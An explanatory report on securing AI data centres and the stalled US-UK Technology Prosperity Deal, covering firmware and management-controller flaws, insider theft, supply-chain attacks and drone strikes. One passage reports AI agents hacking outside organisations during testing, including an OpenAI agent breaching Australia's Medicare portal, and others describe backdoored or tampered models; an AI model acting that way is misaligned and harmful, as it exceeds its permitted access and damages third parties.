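# Secure AI infrastructure and AI hardware innovation as joint aims of government and industry

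## What is secure AI infrastructure?

Secure AI infrastructure is a computing environment, protected against theft, tampering and disruption, in which organisations develop and run advanced AI models. Most of it is in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers and the chips, cables and software that the servers use. Its owners most want to protect the model weights, the numbers that encode everything a trained model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

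By mid-2025, new models cost more than $1 billion to train, and some may cost $100 billion by 2030, according to *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), a paper on AI infrastructure from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. Governments have started to treat protecting these models as partly their responsibility. In September 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to explore both secure AI infrastructure and AI hardware innovation (new chips and the parts around them).

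### From the building inward

An AI data centre needs a fence, a building and a very large electricity connection. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to build about ten AI sites of 300 megawatts to 1 gigawatt each. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling plant matters as much as the power supply. Both depend on operational technology, the industrial control computers that switch breakers and set pump speeds. An intruder who took control of these computers could shut down the chips without logging in to a server.

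Electronic equipment also gives off electromagnetic emissions, which security engineers call emanations, and someone with the right receiver can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is doing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of gaps in existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that those standards rarely recommend enough control of emanations outside classified sites.

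*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides the computers in an AI data centre into four zones. Users and outside networks connect through an access zone, administrators configure and monitor the machines from a management zone, a storage zone holds the data, and a computing zone trains and runs the models. Guo and Tomlinson borrowed the scheme from scientific supercomputers, but they note that the access zone has far more to do in an AI data centre. Models often fetch company documents or database records from outside while they compose an answer, so operators cannot simply disconnect the data centre from outside networks.

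The servers in the computing zone mainly serve to supply data to their accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. High-bandwidth memory sits next to each accelerator and delivers data fast enough to keep up with it. While a model runs, this memory holds the weights and the intermediate results from each user's text. Disk encryption doesn't protect this data, because the accelerator needs the numbers in readable form to multiply them.

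One accelerator is far too small to train a leading model, so engineers join thousands of them through the interconnect, the high-speed links that let accelerators, servers and storage work as one machine. NVLink can connect the accelerators within a rack, and InfiniBand or a similar technology connects the racks. Security specialists seem to agree that these links are a weak spot. The Foundation for American Innovation says ordinary security controls need to be adapted or replaced for accelerator networks and management networks. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from industry and researchers, seeks better ways to detect intruders who move between systems through these links or copy data out over them.

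Firmware is the low-level software that comes with a device and runs beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list threats to two pieces of it. One is UEFI, which starts a server before the operating system loads. The other runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators who manage thousands of machines use this controller to restart or reinstall a server remotely, even if it has crashed or been switched off. An intruder can use the same controller to work beneath any security software on the server.

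The infrastructure also includes the drivers, the mathematical libraries, the scheduler that assigns jobs, the program that serves the finished model to users, and the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. One person could carry that file out on an ordinary pocket-sized drive, even though the site that produces and runs the model may need as much power as a city.

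### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the harm an attacker can do by which of three properties it damages, none of them specific to AI. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission. Availability means that it works when its users need it.

When a thief copies a model's weights, the owner loses only their confidentiality. The original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time. There is also no good remedy, because the owner cannot change a copied model's capabilities the way it could change a stolen password.

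Altered weights are a failure of integrity. An intruder could, for example, adjust a model that writes software so that it inserts a security flaw whenever a certain company's name comes up and behaves normally otherwise. Nobody will find the change by reading through billions of numbers. Operators can instead compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in use. This catches any change made after approval, but not tampering during training, because the approved file would already be compromised.

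A stopped training run is a loss of availability. Hardware often fails at this scale, so developers save the state of the run at intervals and resume from the last checkpoint. If an attacker cuts the cooling to 10,000 accelerators three hours after the last checkpoint, the developer loses 30,000 accelerator-hours of work, plus the time needed for repairs.

These goals conflict with each other. Saving checkpoints protects availability, but each checkpoint is a full copy of the unfinished model, so a thief has more places to steal it from. The UK government acknowledges a related tension, as it wants strong protection for weights and other sensitive data without harm to performance and availability.

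### What governments mean by "secure"

The British definition dates from 29 January 2026. In it the UK government describes secure AI infrastructure as "the computing environment that enables the development and deployment of advanced AI models". Taken literally, those words cover any AI infrastructure, secure or not. The security comes in with the aim of the accompanying research programme, which is to protect model weights and other sensitive assets, and with the attacks that officials have in mind. They list four kinds of successful attack:

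- theft of AI models, including their weights
- compromise of sensitive data that AI systems process
- attempts to modify a system's behaviour or disrupt its service
- compromise of systems and security measures through the actions of autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own

Theft and data compromise are failures of confidentiality. Officials list modified behaviour and disrupted service together, but modified behaviour is a failure of integrity and disrupted service is a failure of availability. The agents category differs from the others because it describes who does the damage, and an agent could in principle cause any of the other losses.

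It was also the least familiar item on the list in January, but that had changed by October, when *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a series of cases in which leading models had hacked outside organisations, including governments, during testing. An OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the breach took months to detect and disclose. The attacks hit outside systems, not the data centres that hosted the agents. But an agent already runs inside its host's computing environment, which is a better starting position than most human attackers get.

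Three public bodies backed the January definition: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026, a new prime minister decided to divide DSIT's functions among other departments, and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

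American officials use "secure" more loosely. The main text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. Part of it matches the British meaning closely, calling on federal agencies to help AI developers protect their work from malicious cyber actors and insiders. In an annotated copy published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan writes that this would take cyber, physical and personnel security good enough to prevent both sabotage and the theft of model weights. She wants the government to help data centre operators as well as AI companies.

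Elsewhere in the plan, security depends on where equipment comes from. The administration wants to build the domestic AI computing stack on American products and keep foreign adversaries' information and communications technology, including software, out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI. According to Geoff Gertz, another CNAS commentator, the Commerce Department has had the power to block such imports since a 2019 executive order.

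Judging a device's security by its country of origin makes some sense, because a hostile supplier could hide a back door in the device or stop sending updates for it. But origin affects few other risks. An American server with an old, unpatched management controller would pass a test of origin and still let an intruder in.

"Secure" can also mean fit for secret work. The White House wants high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the plan's full text, which also uses the word in a milder sense. It describes "secure compute environments" at two science agencies, where researchers could use restricted federal data under controlled access. In practice, the senses overlap. Guo and Tomlinson cite the plan's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres as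 a reason for their work, but NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve.

Definitions also vary in scope. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, much as the British definition does, and leave the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a wider scheme of six layers, including physical access and geopolitics. A narrow scope makes the research manageable, but attackers can exploit weaknesses outside it, for example by bribing a technician to remove the drives from a well-defended server.

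### Secure and sovereign

Politicians often pair "sovereign" with "secure", but sovereignty concerns who controls the machines and does not by itself make them secure. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government's plan for the country's computing capacity, defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters most: to direct computing power to national priorities, protect sensitive data, and support British research and public services on the country's own terms. In practice, the government wants capacity located in the UK. It expressly rejects isolation and self-sufficiency, and intends to keep buying from the best foreign suppliers.

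The Tony Blair Institute gives two practical reasons for Britain to control its own AI infrastructure. Some data, such as national security or health records, may be too sensitive to send abroad. And if computing power runs short, even a friendly country might serve its own users first, in which case Britain would lose access without any cyberattack.

A system under state control can still be easy to break into. Muncaster describes hackathons in which the British government's cyber coordination centre used leading AI models to search public sector IT and found more than 400 software flaws, which engineers have since patched. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said separately that a central monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These were ordinary government systems under full national control, not AI supercomputers, but an AI supercomputer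 could be neglected in the same way.

Infrastructure can also be secure without being sovereign. An American company's data centre in Britain, with vetted staff, up-to-date firmware and close monitoring of every link, could be much harder to steal from than a badly run public facility. But its British users would still depend on decisions made by the company or the US government. The US government is in effect offering other countries something similar. Under the action plan that CNAS annotated, American consortia would export complete packages of hardware, models and software, in deals that meet security requirements approved by the United States. A buyer could end up with a well-protected site but little sovereignty.

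Government control and security overlap when data is sensitive, because a government can protect that data better if it decides where the data goes and who may access it. Control lets a government require good security, but someone still has to implement it.

### AI hardware, as target and as protection

The second of the joint aims has its own official definition in Britain. In the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, AI hardware means the chips and semiconductor technologies that underpin AI. The government sorts them into four groups:

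| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Compute | accelerators and other AI chips, for training models and for running them |
| Photonic interconnects and data movement | links between chips and systems, including links that use light, plus memory and storage |
| Sensing | cameras, radar, lidar and other devices that gather data for AI systems |
| Power and energy systems | power electronics in materials such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride |

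AI hardware includes devices outside the data centre, such as the radar sensor in a self-driving car. It excludes the building, the cooling plant and the software, although an AI data centre cannot work without them. AI hardware overlaps with secure infrastructure mainly in the accelerators, the interconnect and the memory, where a grant for a new chip can also become a decision about security.

The chip needs protection because the most valuable data passes through it in usable form and because an attacker can try to replace its firmware. The UK government says the rapid development of AI is exposing new hardware vulnerabilities, especially in memory security. An attacker can make many programs read or write parts of memory they should not access, and can use such errors to steal data or take over the machine.

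The chip can help protect an AI system because everything else runs on top of it. CHERI, a processor design from the UK, enforces memory limits in hardware, so the processor blocks an out-of-bounds access even when the programmer has made a mistake. The government says that CHERI can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, which is a fair description for memory errors. It would not stop an administrator with permission to read a model's weights from selling them.

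Other protections use a root of trust, a small piece of hardware that holds secret keys and that later security checks depend on. It lets a server produce signed evidence that it is running approved software. But an attacker who subverts the root of trust can make a compromised server pass every check that relies on it, so the more protection designers move into the chip, the more an attacker gains by compromising it. A flaw in the silicon may also remain until someone replaces the chip, whereas operators can replace faulty software overnight.

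## What have governments and companies agreed to do together?

In one line of the Technology Prosperity Deal, the United States and Britain promised to explore both aims. President Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed the deal on 18 September 2025. Technology companies announced large investments in Britain at the same time, and four months later the British government announced a research programme on secure AI infrastructure.

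### One line in a memorandum

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear power, quantum technology and a handful of security topics. The AI part lists eight areas for cooperation. In the sixth, the governments speak only of "exploring opportunities" to work together on "building secure AI infrastructure and supporting AI hardware innovation". The memorandum gives no further detail on either aim, such as a definition, a responsible agency or a date. It does not require the new hardware to be secure or the infrastructure to use it.

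The two governments were more specific about other things, such as joint research on AI in science. They named the agencies on both sides, chose topics such as fusion energy and cancer medicine, and planned to allocate computing time through their public AI research resources. "Exploring" is also the most tentative verb in the AI list, where other items start with "establishing" or "promoting".

In the item just before it, the two governments say they intend to promote American and British AI abroad and "to offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", so that a foreign buyer could get everything it needs from the two allies. They are formally equal partners in this, but in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described the deal as the United States "exporting its world-class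 tech stack", which makes Britain sound more like a customer than a fellow exporter.

In the last item, the governments promise to advance the partnership between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two institutes are to work on measurement and standards for AI models, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. This is a firmer basis for cooperation because both institutes already exist and have technical staff, but their joint work covers AI models rather than the chips and data centers that run them.

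A later section of the memorandum, on research security, is more relevant to protecting infrastructure. In it, the governments intend to share information on how to spot threats to research and to cooperate more on threat analysis "in key technology areas". Officials could plausibly use this cooperation to warn each other about attacks on AI developers, although the section does not mention data centres.

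The US-UK memorandum fits Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan on computing and data infrastructure, according to Sarah Cameron, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. But she saw an "apparent disconnect" elsewhere, because the British plan stresses regulation, safety and assurance (independent evidence that a system is as safe as its maker says), and the memorandum does not.

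The memorandum's closing terms are weak even for a diplomatic document. They create no legal obligations and commit neither government to spend anything. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. Ministers planned to set up a working group within six months and hold a formal review within twelve, but both periods start only when the memorandum becomes operative, which depends on "substantive progress" in carrying out a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. The governments set no test for progress and appointed nobody to judge it, so either could hold up work on AI security over a trade dispute about beef or steel.

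### The stall and the partial revival

The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain within three months. On 16 December 2025, Kratsios wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* shows that he cited the section of the memorandum that contains the trade condition, so the United States was acting within the deal's terms.

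Accounts differ on what the United States wanted from Britain. IT Pro mentions barriers to trade in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel, while the Financial Times reported frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), the New York Times named food safety, online safety rules and the digital services tax. British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax.

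The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. The office of the US Trade Representative had already called the tax "discriminatory" in its *Fact Sheet* on the May trade deal, and complained that Britain had been unwilling to address it fully. So the tax was apparently not among the commitments that Kratsios wanted Britain to implement, but this made little practical difference because the condition of "substantive progress" was so loose.

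British ministers were reluctant to call the deal suspended. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether it was, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that Britain looked forward to resuming work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), an online record of parliamentary answers. Talks restarted in February, but Miller (2026) reported in *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion* that they focused at first on nuclear power and fusion rather than AI infrastructure.

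If the memorandum had taken effect when it was signed, the ministerial working group would have been due by 18 March. When an MP asked about the group in April, Narayan answered that the two sides were still discussing governance and delivery timelines, according to Parallel Parliament. He had used almost the same words in a February answer.

The tax dispute worsened in June, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax on American technology companies, as *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) reported. By August the new British government under Andy Burnham had softened its position, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). The wider trade dispute continued in September, when the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that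 Britain's alignment with the European Union was complicating efforts to expand the trade deal, according to *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (Euronews, 2026).

Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that in late October the two governments were tentatively negotiating the deal again, but had only partly revived it and had not resolved their disputes over the tax and the Online Safety Act. Kirkwood cites a report that Britain would replace the tax once a global solution exists, a much smaller concession than scrapping it.

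The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed the request, according to an October Telegraph report carried by the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). If the report is right, the American government for a time obstructed the work of an institute with which it had promised to deepen cooperation. The memorandum has no legal force, so Britain could do little except complain.

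### The investments that came with it

Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. TechRepublic puts Microsoft's share at £22 billion and Google's at £5 billion. The memorandum does not include these pledges, so a company can withdraw one without breaching it. Two of the best-known projects have since had difficulties.

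On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project with Nvidia and the British start-up Nscale. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Its regulatory worries were mainly about copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Bloomberg Law also attributes the pause to OpenAI cutting back ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing, a reason the company did not give. Later press reports describe the project as abandoned, but in April OpenAI said only that it was pausing and still exploring the idea.

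Microsoft's withdrawal was more definite but narrower. It had agreed to lease computing capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, but confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) puts the site's cost at about £2 billion and describes Microsoft as its anchor tenant, the main customer the project relied on.

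Microsoft has not given a reason for pulling out of the Loughton data centre deal. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reports that Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue" and that, according to British media, grid officials had told Nscale to expect no power before the 2030s. Microsoft says its decision affects one site and that it remains committed to Nscale, which is looking for other sources of power for Loughton. A person familiar with the matter said the site made up only a small part of the two companies' agreements. Starmer had called Loughton the largest "sovereign" AI data centre in the UK, even though its main customer was to be an American cloud company.

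OpenAI complained about the price of electricity, while the complaint at Loughton was the lack of a power connection, which settling the tax dispute would not provide. Neither company blamed security requirements or the stalled memorandum.

### Britain's research programme

In January 2026, DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published a call for information, the first public step in their joint research programme. They ask companies for something quite modest and offer little in return.

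The UK government addressed the call to model developers, cloud and data centre operators, server and chip makers, security companies, cryptographers and universities, among others. Officials asked them which threats they considered most serious, what they were doing about them, and where those defences fell short. They also asked about eight possible research areas, including secure start-up of machines and monitoring of the links between accelerators.

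For each proposed technology, officials wanted to know:

- how mature it was and when it could realistically be in use
- what it would cost in money and performance
- whether operators could add it to existing machines or would have to build it in from the start
- where Britain was already strong and where it would need foreign partners
- what tests would show that it worked

Officials also asked who would buy better security, how much risk those customers would accept and what level of investment made sense. They probably asked because they were unsure of the demand.

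Respondents to the call for information had until 23:59 on 28 February to send up to five pages, plus annexes. The industry association techUK publicised the call in *Government seeks views on opportunities and challenges in secure AI infrastructure* (2026) and organised a discussion for its members, announced in *Member roundtable*. At least two organisations published their replies, both dated 27 February. HackerOne, a company that organises outside hackers to find security flaws, published *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data in use, published *Response to Call for Information* (2026). Both have an interest in what the government decides to fund, as is normal for respondents to such calls, so officials have to discount some of their enthusiasm.

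The rules also limited what the government could learn. Officials wanted unclassified, high-level answers without sensitive security details, and warned that freedom of information law might apply to the responses. Those limits are sensible for responses sent to an open email address, but a data centre operator that knows exactly how an intruder could reach its model weights will not describe that in its response. The call was therefore better suited to finding out which technologies exist than which data centres are vulnerable.

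Officials said they would use the replies to refine the programme's priorities, shape "near-term technical pilot activity" and continue talks with industry and international partners. The pilots would include structured tests in a controlled environment. Officials also said they might publish a short summary without naming respondents, and stated twice that the call was not a procurement. In May 2026, the UK government's page for the call still showed no update since January, and there appears to be no public record of a summary, pilot or funding.

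The break-up of DSIT in July is unlikely to have helped. The AI Security Institute still has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan promised the institute a significant role in developing an international understanding of technical standards, and said AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Such standards could eventually cover secure infrastructure.

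### Agreements with other partners

The United States also signed technology prosperity deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. That December it launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries focused on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The group seeks security largely by buying from trusted countries, much as parts of the American AI plan judge equipment by its origin.

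In September 2026, Britain and the United States announced a newer agreement, a defence partnership between the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). The partners want to use AI and autonomous systems to protect critical infrastructure, whereas the similarly worded line in the Technology Prosperity Deal is about protecting the infrastructure on which AI runs.

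Britain is also looking to work more closely with the EU on cybersecurity and AI, under plans from November 2026 described in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). The plans make sense for a country whose American deal is half-suspended, but they may also add to Greer's complaints.

### What each side can enforce

These arrangements differ most in what happens when one side loses interest.

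| Form of cooperation | What each side gives | What either side can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Statements of what it intends to do | Usually nothing |
| Information request | Companies give knowledge; the government gives a hearing | Nothing |
| Joint research | Staff, money, computing time or test sites | The terms of any grant or research contract |
| Shared threat information | Warnings and details of attacks | Nothing if sharing is voluntary; penalties if a law requires reports and sets them |
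| Purchase contract | The buyer gives money; the supplier gives a product or service | Delivery and payment, within the contract's exit terms |

Governments sign many memoranda because they are easy to sign. They can still be useful because they give officials a reason to meet and a text to cite when they ask for a budget. Stargate UK was also based on a memorandum, between OpenAI and the British government, but OpenAI paused the project when it no longer liked the conditions.

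Joint research needs more commitment because someone has to provide engineers and machines. It can start outside government, as with the SL5 Task Force, which brings specialists together to work out how an AI data centre could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Threat information is harder to share than the memorandum's wording suggests. A company that reports a break-in may alarm its customers, and an intelligence agency that issues a warning may expose how it learned of the attack. Voluntary schemes therefore depend on trust between particular people, which a trade dispute can damage. The Trump administration's AI task force has moved towards compulsory reporting, saying on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. This gives the government information about attacks and failures, but does not oblige officials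 to tell companies anything in return.

Purchase contracts give the parties the most to enforce, although customers can end them, as Microsoft's exit from Loughton showed. Their main advantage for security is that a buyer can write protection into the specification and refuse a product that falls short. The British government takes a similar approach to new AI chips through an advance market commitment, a promise to buy chips that do not yet exist if they meet its requirements once finished.

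## What threatens an AI data centre?

Before writing protection into a contract, a buyer has to decide which attacks to guard against, and the public record documents some much better than others. Iranian drones have destroyed customers' data in Amazon's Gulf data centres, and an American court has sentenced a former Google engineer for stealing designs for AI supercomputers. But there is no well-documented public case of someone breaking into a data centre and copying a leading model's weights, the attack that governments seem to worry about most. For that threat, governments rely mainly on researchers' demonstrations and official warnings, which show what is possible but not how often it happens.

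### Breaking in over the network

Anyone with an internet connection can try to hack into a data centre. Criminals mostly want a ransom or data they can sell. A foreign intelligence service might want a model's weights, or covert access to what users send to it. The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft uses this assumption to plan for the highest level of security and does not present it as a description of a known operation.

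The best-documented way into an AI data centre is through the baseboard management controllers that administrators use to run servers remotely. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in one of these controllers to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It was the first controller flaw on the list, according to *A Historic First*, a blog post by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record, shows that an attacker could bypass the login remotely on some versions of AMI's controller software. CISA set a three-week deadline to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

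The listing is good evidence that someone attacked real servers this way, but it does not identify the victims, so an AI data centre may or may not have been among them.

Researchers keep finding more of these flaws. In July, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported that more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet still had a 13-year-old weakness. In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, disclosed ways to bypass the login in OpenBMC, an open-source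 alternative.

The scans counted machines that attackers might reach, and nobody knows how many they have entered. A large AI developer is unlikely to leave its controllers on the open internet, so those reachable only from its internal network probably matter more. An attacker who has already entered that network with a stolen password could use these controllers to get beneath the company's security software.

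Attackers may also soon have more flaws to exploit. *The case for Nightingale Datacentres* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Anthropic's Mythos model to search its own code and found over 2,000 bugs, including 400 critical security issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found bugs in the core of Linux and FreeBSD, two operating systems that run most internet servers. Cloudflare could start fixing its bugs at once, but a criminal who found such bugs with a similar model would not report them.

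Some intruders would sabotage an AI system rather than steal from it. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) point out that someone with access could slow a system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. They argue that if attackers can get in, ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to do this than the mathematical attacks on models in the academic literature.

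### Insiders

Employees can steal confidential files using access they already have. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from the company's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. In December 2023, shortly before he left Google, he moved the files to his own computer.

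Ding took designs rather than model weights. The files described Google's custom AI chips and GPU systems, a network card for fast communication inside its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A competitor could use them to avoid some of the expensive mistakes Google had presumably already made.

The court has only partly accepted American officials' account of the case as espionage for China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years.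 Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Prosecutors are appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the start-up programme that had given it seed money in return for a stake, and on three related Chinese firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

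As the verdict now stands, Ding is a thief with business ambitions, and vetting aimed only at foreign agents could easily miss someone like him. An insider could use similar access to steal model weights. States can also recruit or threaten employees, technicians and contractors, but the Ding case does not show how often they do.

### Suppliers and what they supply

Attackers can also tamper with something that the data centre's staff will later install. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. The installer then installed the public copy instead of the real one. Smith and Ingram recount that the package sent out usernames, system settings and files from users' home directories. Such settings often contain passwords, so an attacker could use this kind of theft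 to prepare a larger one. The malicious package replaced a component of PyTorch's nightly test version, which probably limited the number of victims.

Model files can also carry malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A year later, models that exploited the same weakness were still appearing there. If a company loads one of these files without taking precautions, it runs the attacker's code on its own servers.

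Researchers have demonstrated other supply chain attacks that criminals may not have tried. They found mistakes in the automated build system for TensorFlow, another AI toolkit, that would have let an outsider publish a malicious release. Academics have also prepared models whose hidden behaviour appears only when someone compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. A buyer who tested only the full-size version would approve the model, then trigger the behaviour by compressing it.

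Tampering with hardware takes access to a factory or a shipment, so it suits states better than other attackers, whereas almost anyone can upload a malicious software package. Governments worry a great deal about hardware tampering, and the White House wants to keep foreign adversaries' equipment out of the systems that support AI. The concern extends to the chips, which attackers can also target directly.

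There is much less public evidence of deliberate back doors in AI servers than of ordinary defects. The controller flaws that runZero disclosed seem to be honest mistakes, and they affected American manufacturers as well as Chinese ones.

### Drones, power and cooling

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services failed or ran poorly.

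*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the strikes affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to establish how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this claim. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of the military's computing.

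AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. This works well against a fire or a local power cut, but in a war an enemy can attack several zones. In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

In September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

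These were general cloud facilities, and the operator of a large AI training site might find it harder to move its work to another site. A bank can restart its payment system on ordinary servers in another country, but a developer that loses 50,000 accelerators needs another 50,000, connected and powered, and few companies keep that many spare. The model weights would survive if the developer had stored a copy elsewhere.

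An attacker could disable a data centre without hitting the server halls, because cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. The strikes in the Gulf disrupted the power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out fires did further damage. An attacker could also try to stop the cooling by hacking its control computers, and a storm could cut the grid connection. The developer mainly loses time and equipment, which benefits an enemy or competitor that wants the developer delayed.

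Most physical security at data centres is designed to stop people on the ground, such as a spy with a false badge or a saboteur at the fence. An intruder could take drives or plug in a device, although well-documented public cases at AI sites are hard to find. Fences and cameras do little against a drone. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that companies determined to expand in the Gulf may need missile defence for their data centres. That would considerably raise the cost of AI in a region where it is now cheap.

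Kahn also quotes Zachary Kallenborn, a doctoral researcher at King's College London who co-wrote a study of globally critical infrastructure. Kallenborn had spoken to many senior officials and concluded that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way". That was a week after the strikes, and some of those officials may have begun to do so since. Winter-Levy expects more attacks, including outside the Middle East, but this forecast is so far based on one war. A data centre near London faces a much smaller danger from drones than one within easy range of Iran.

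### Copying a model through its answers

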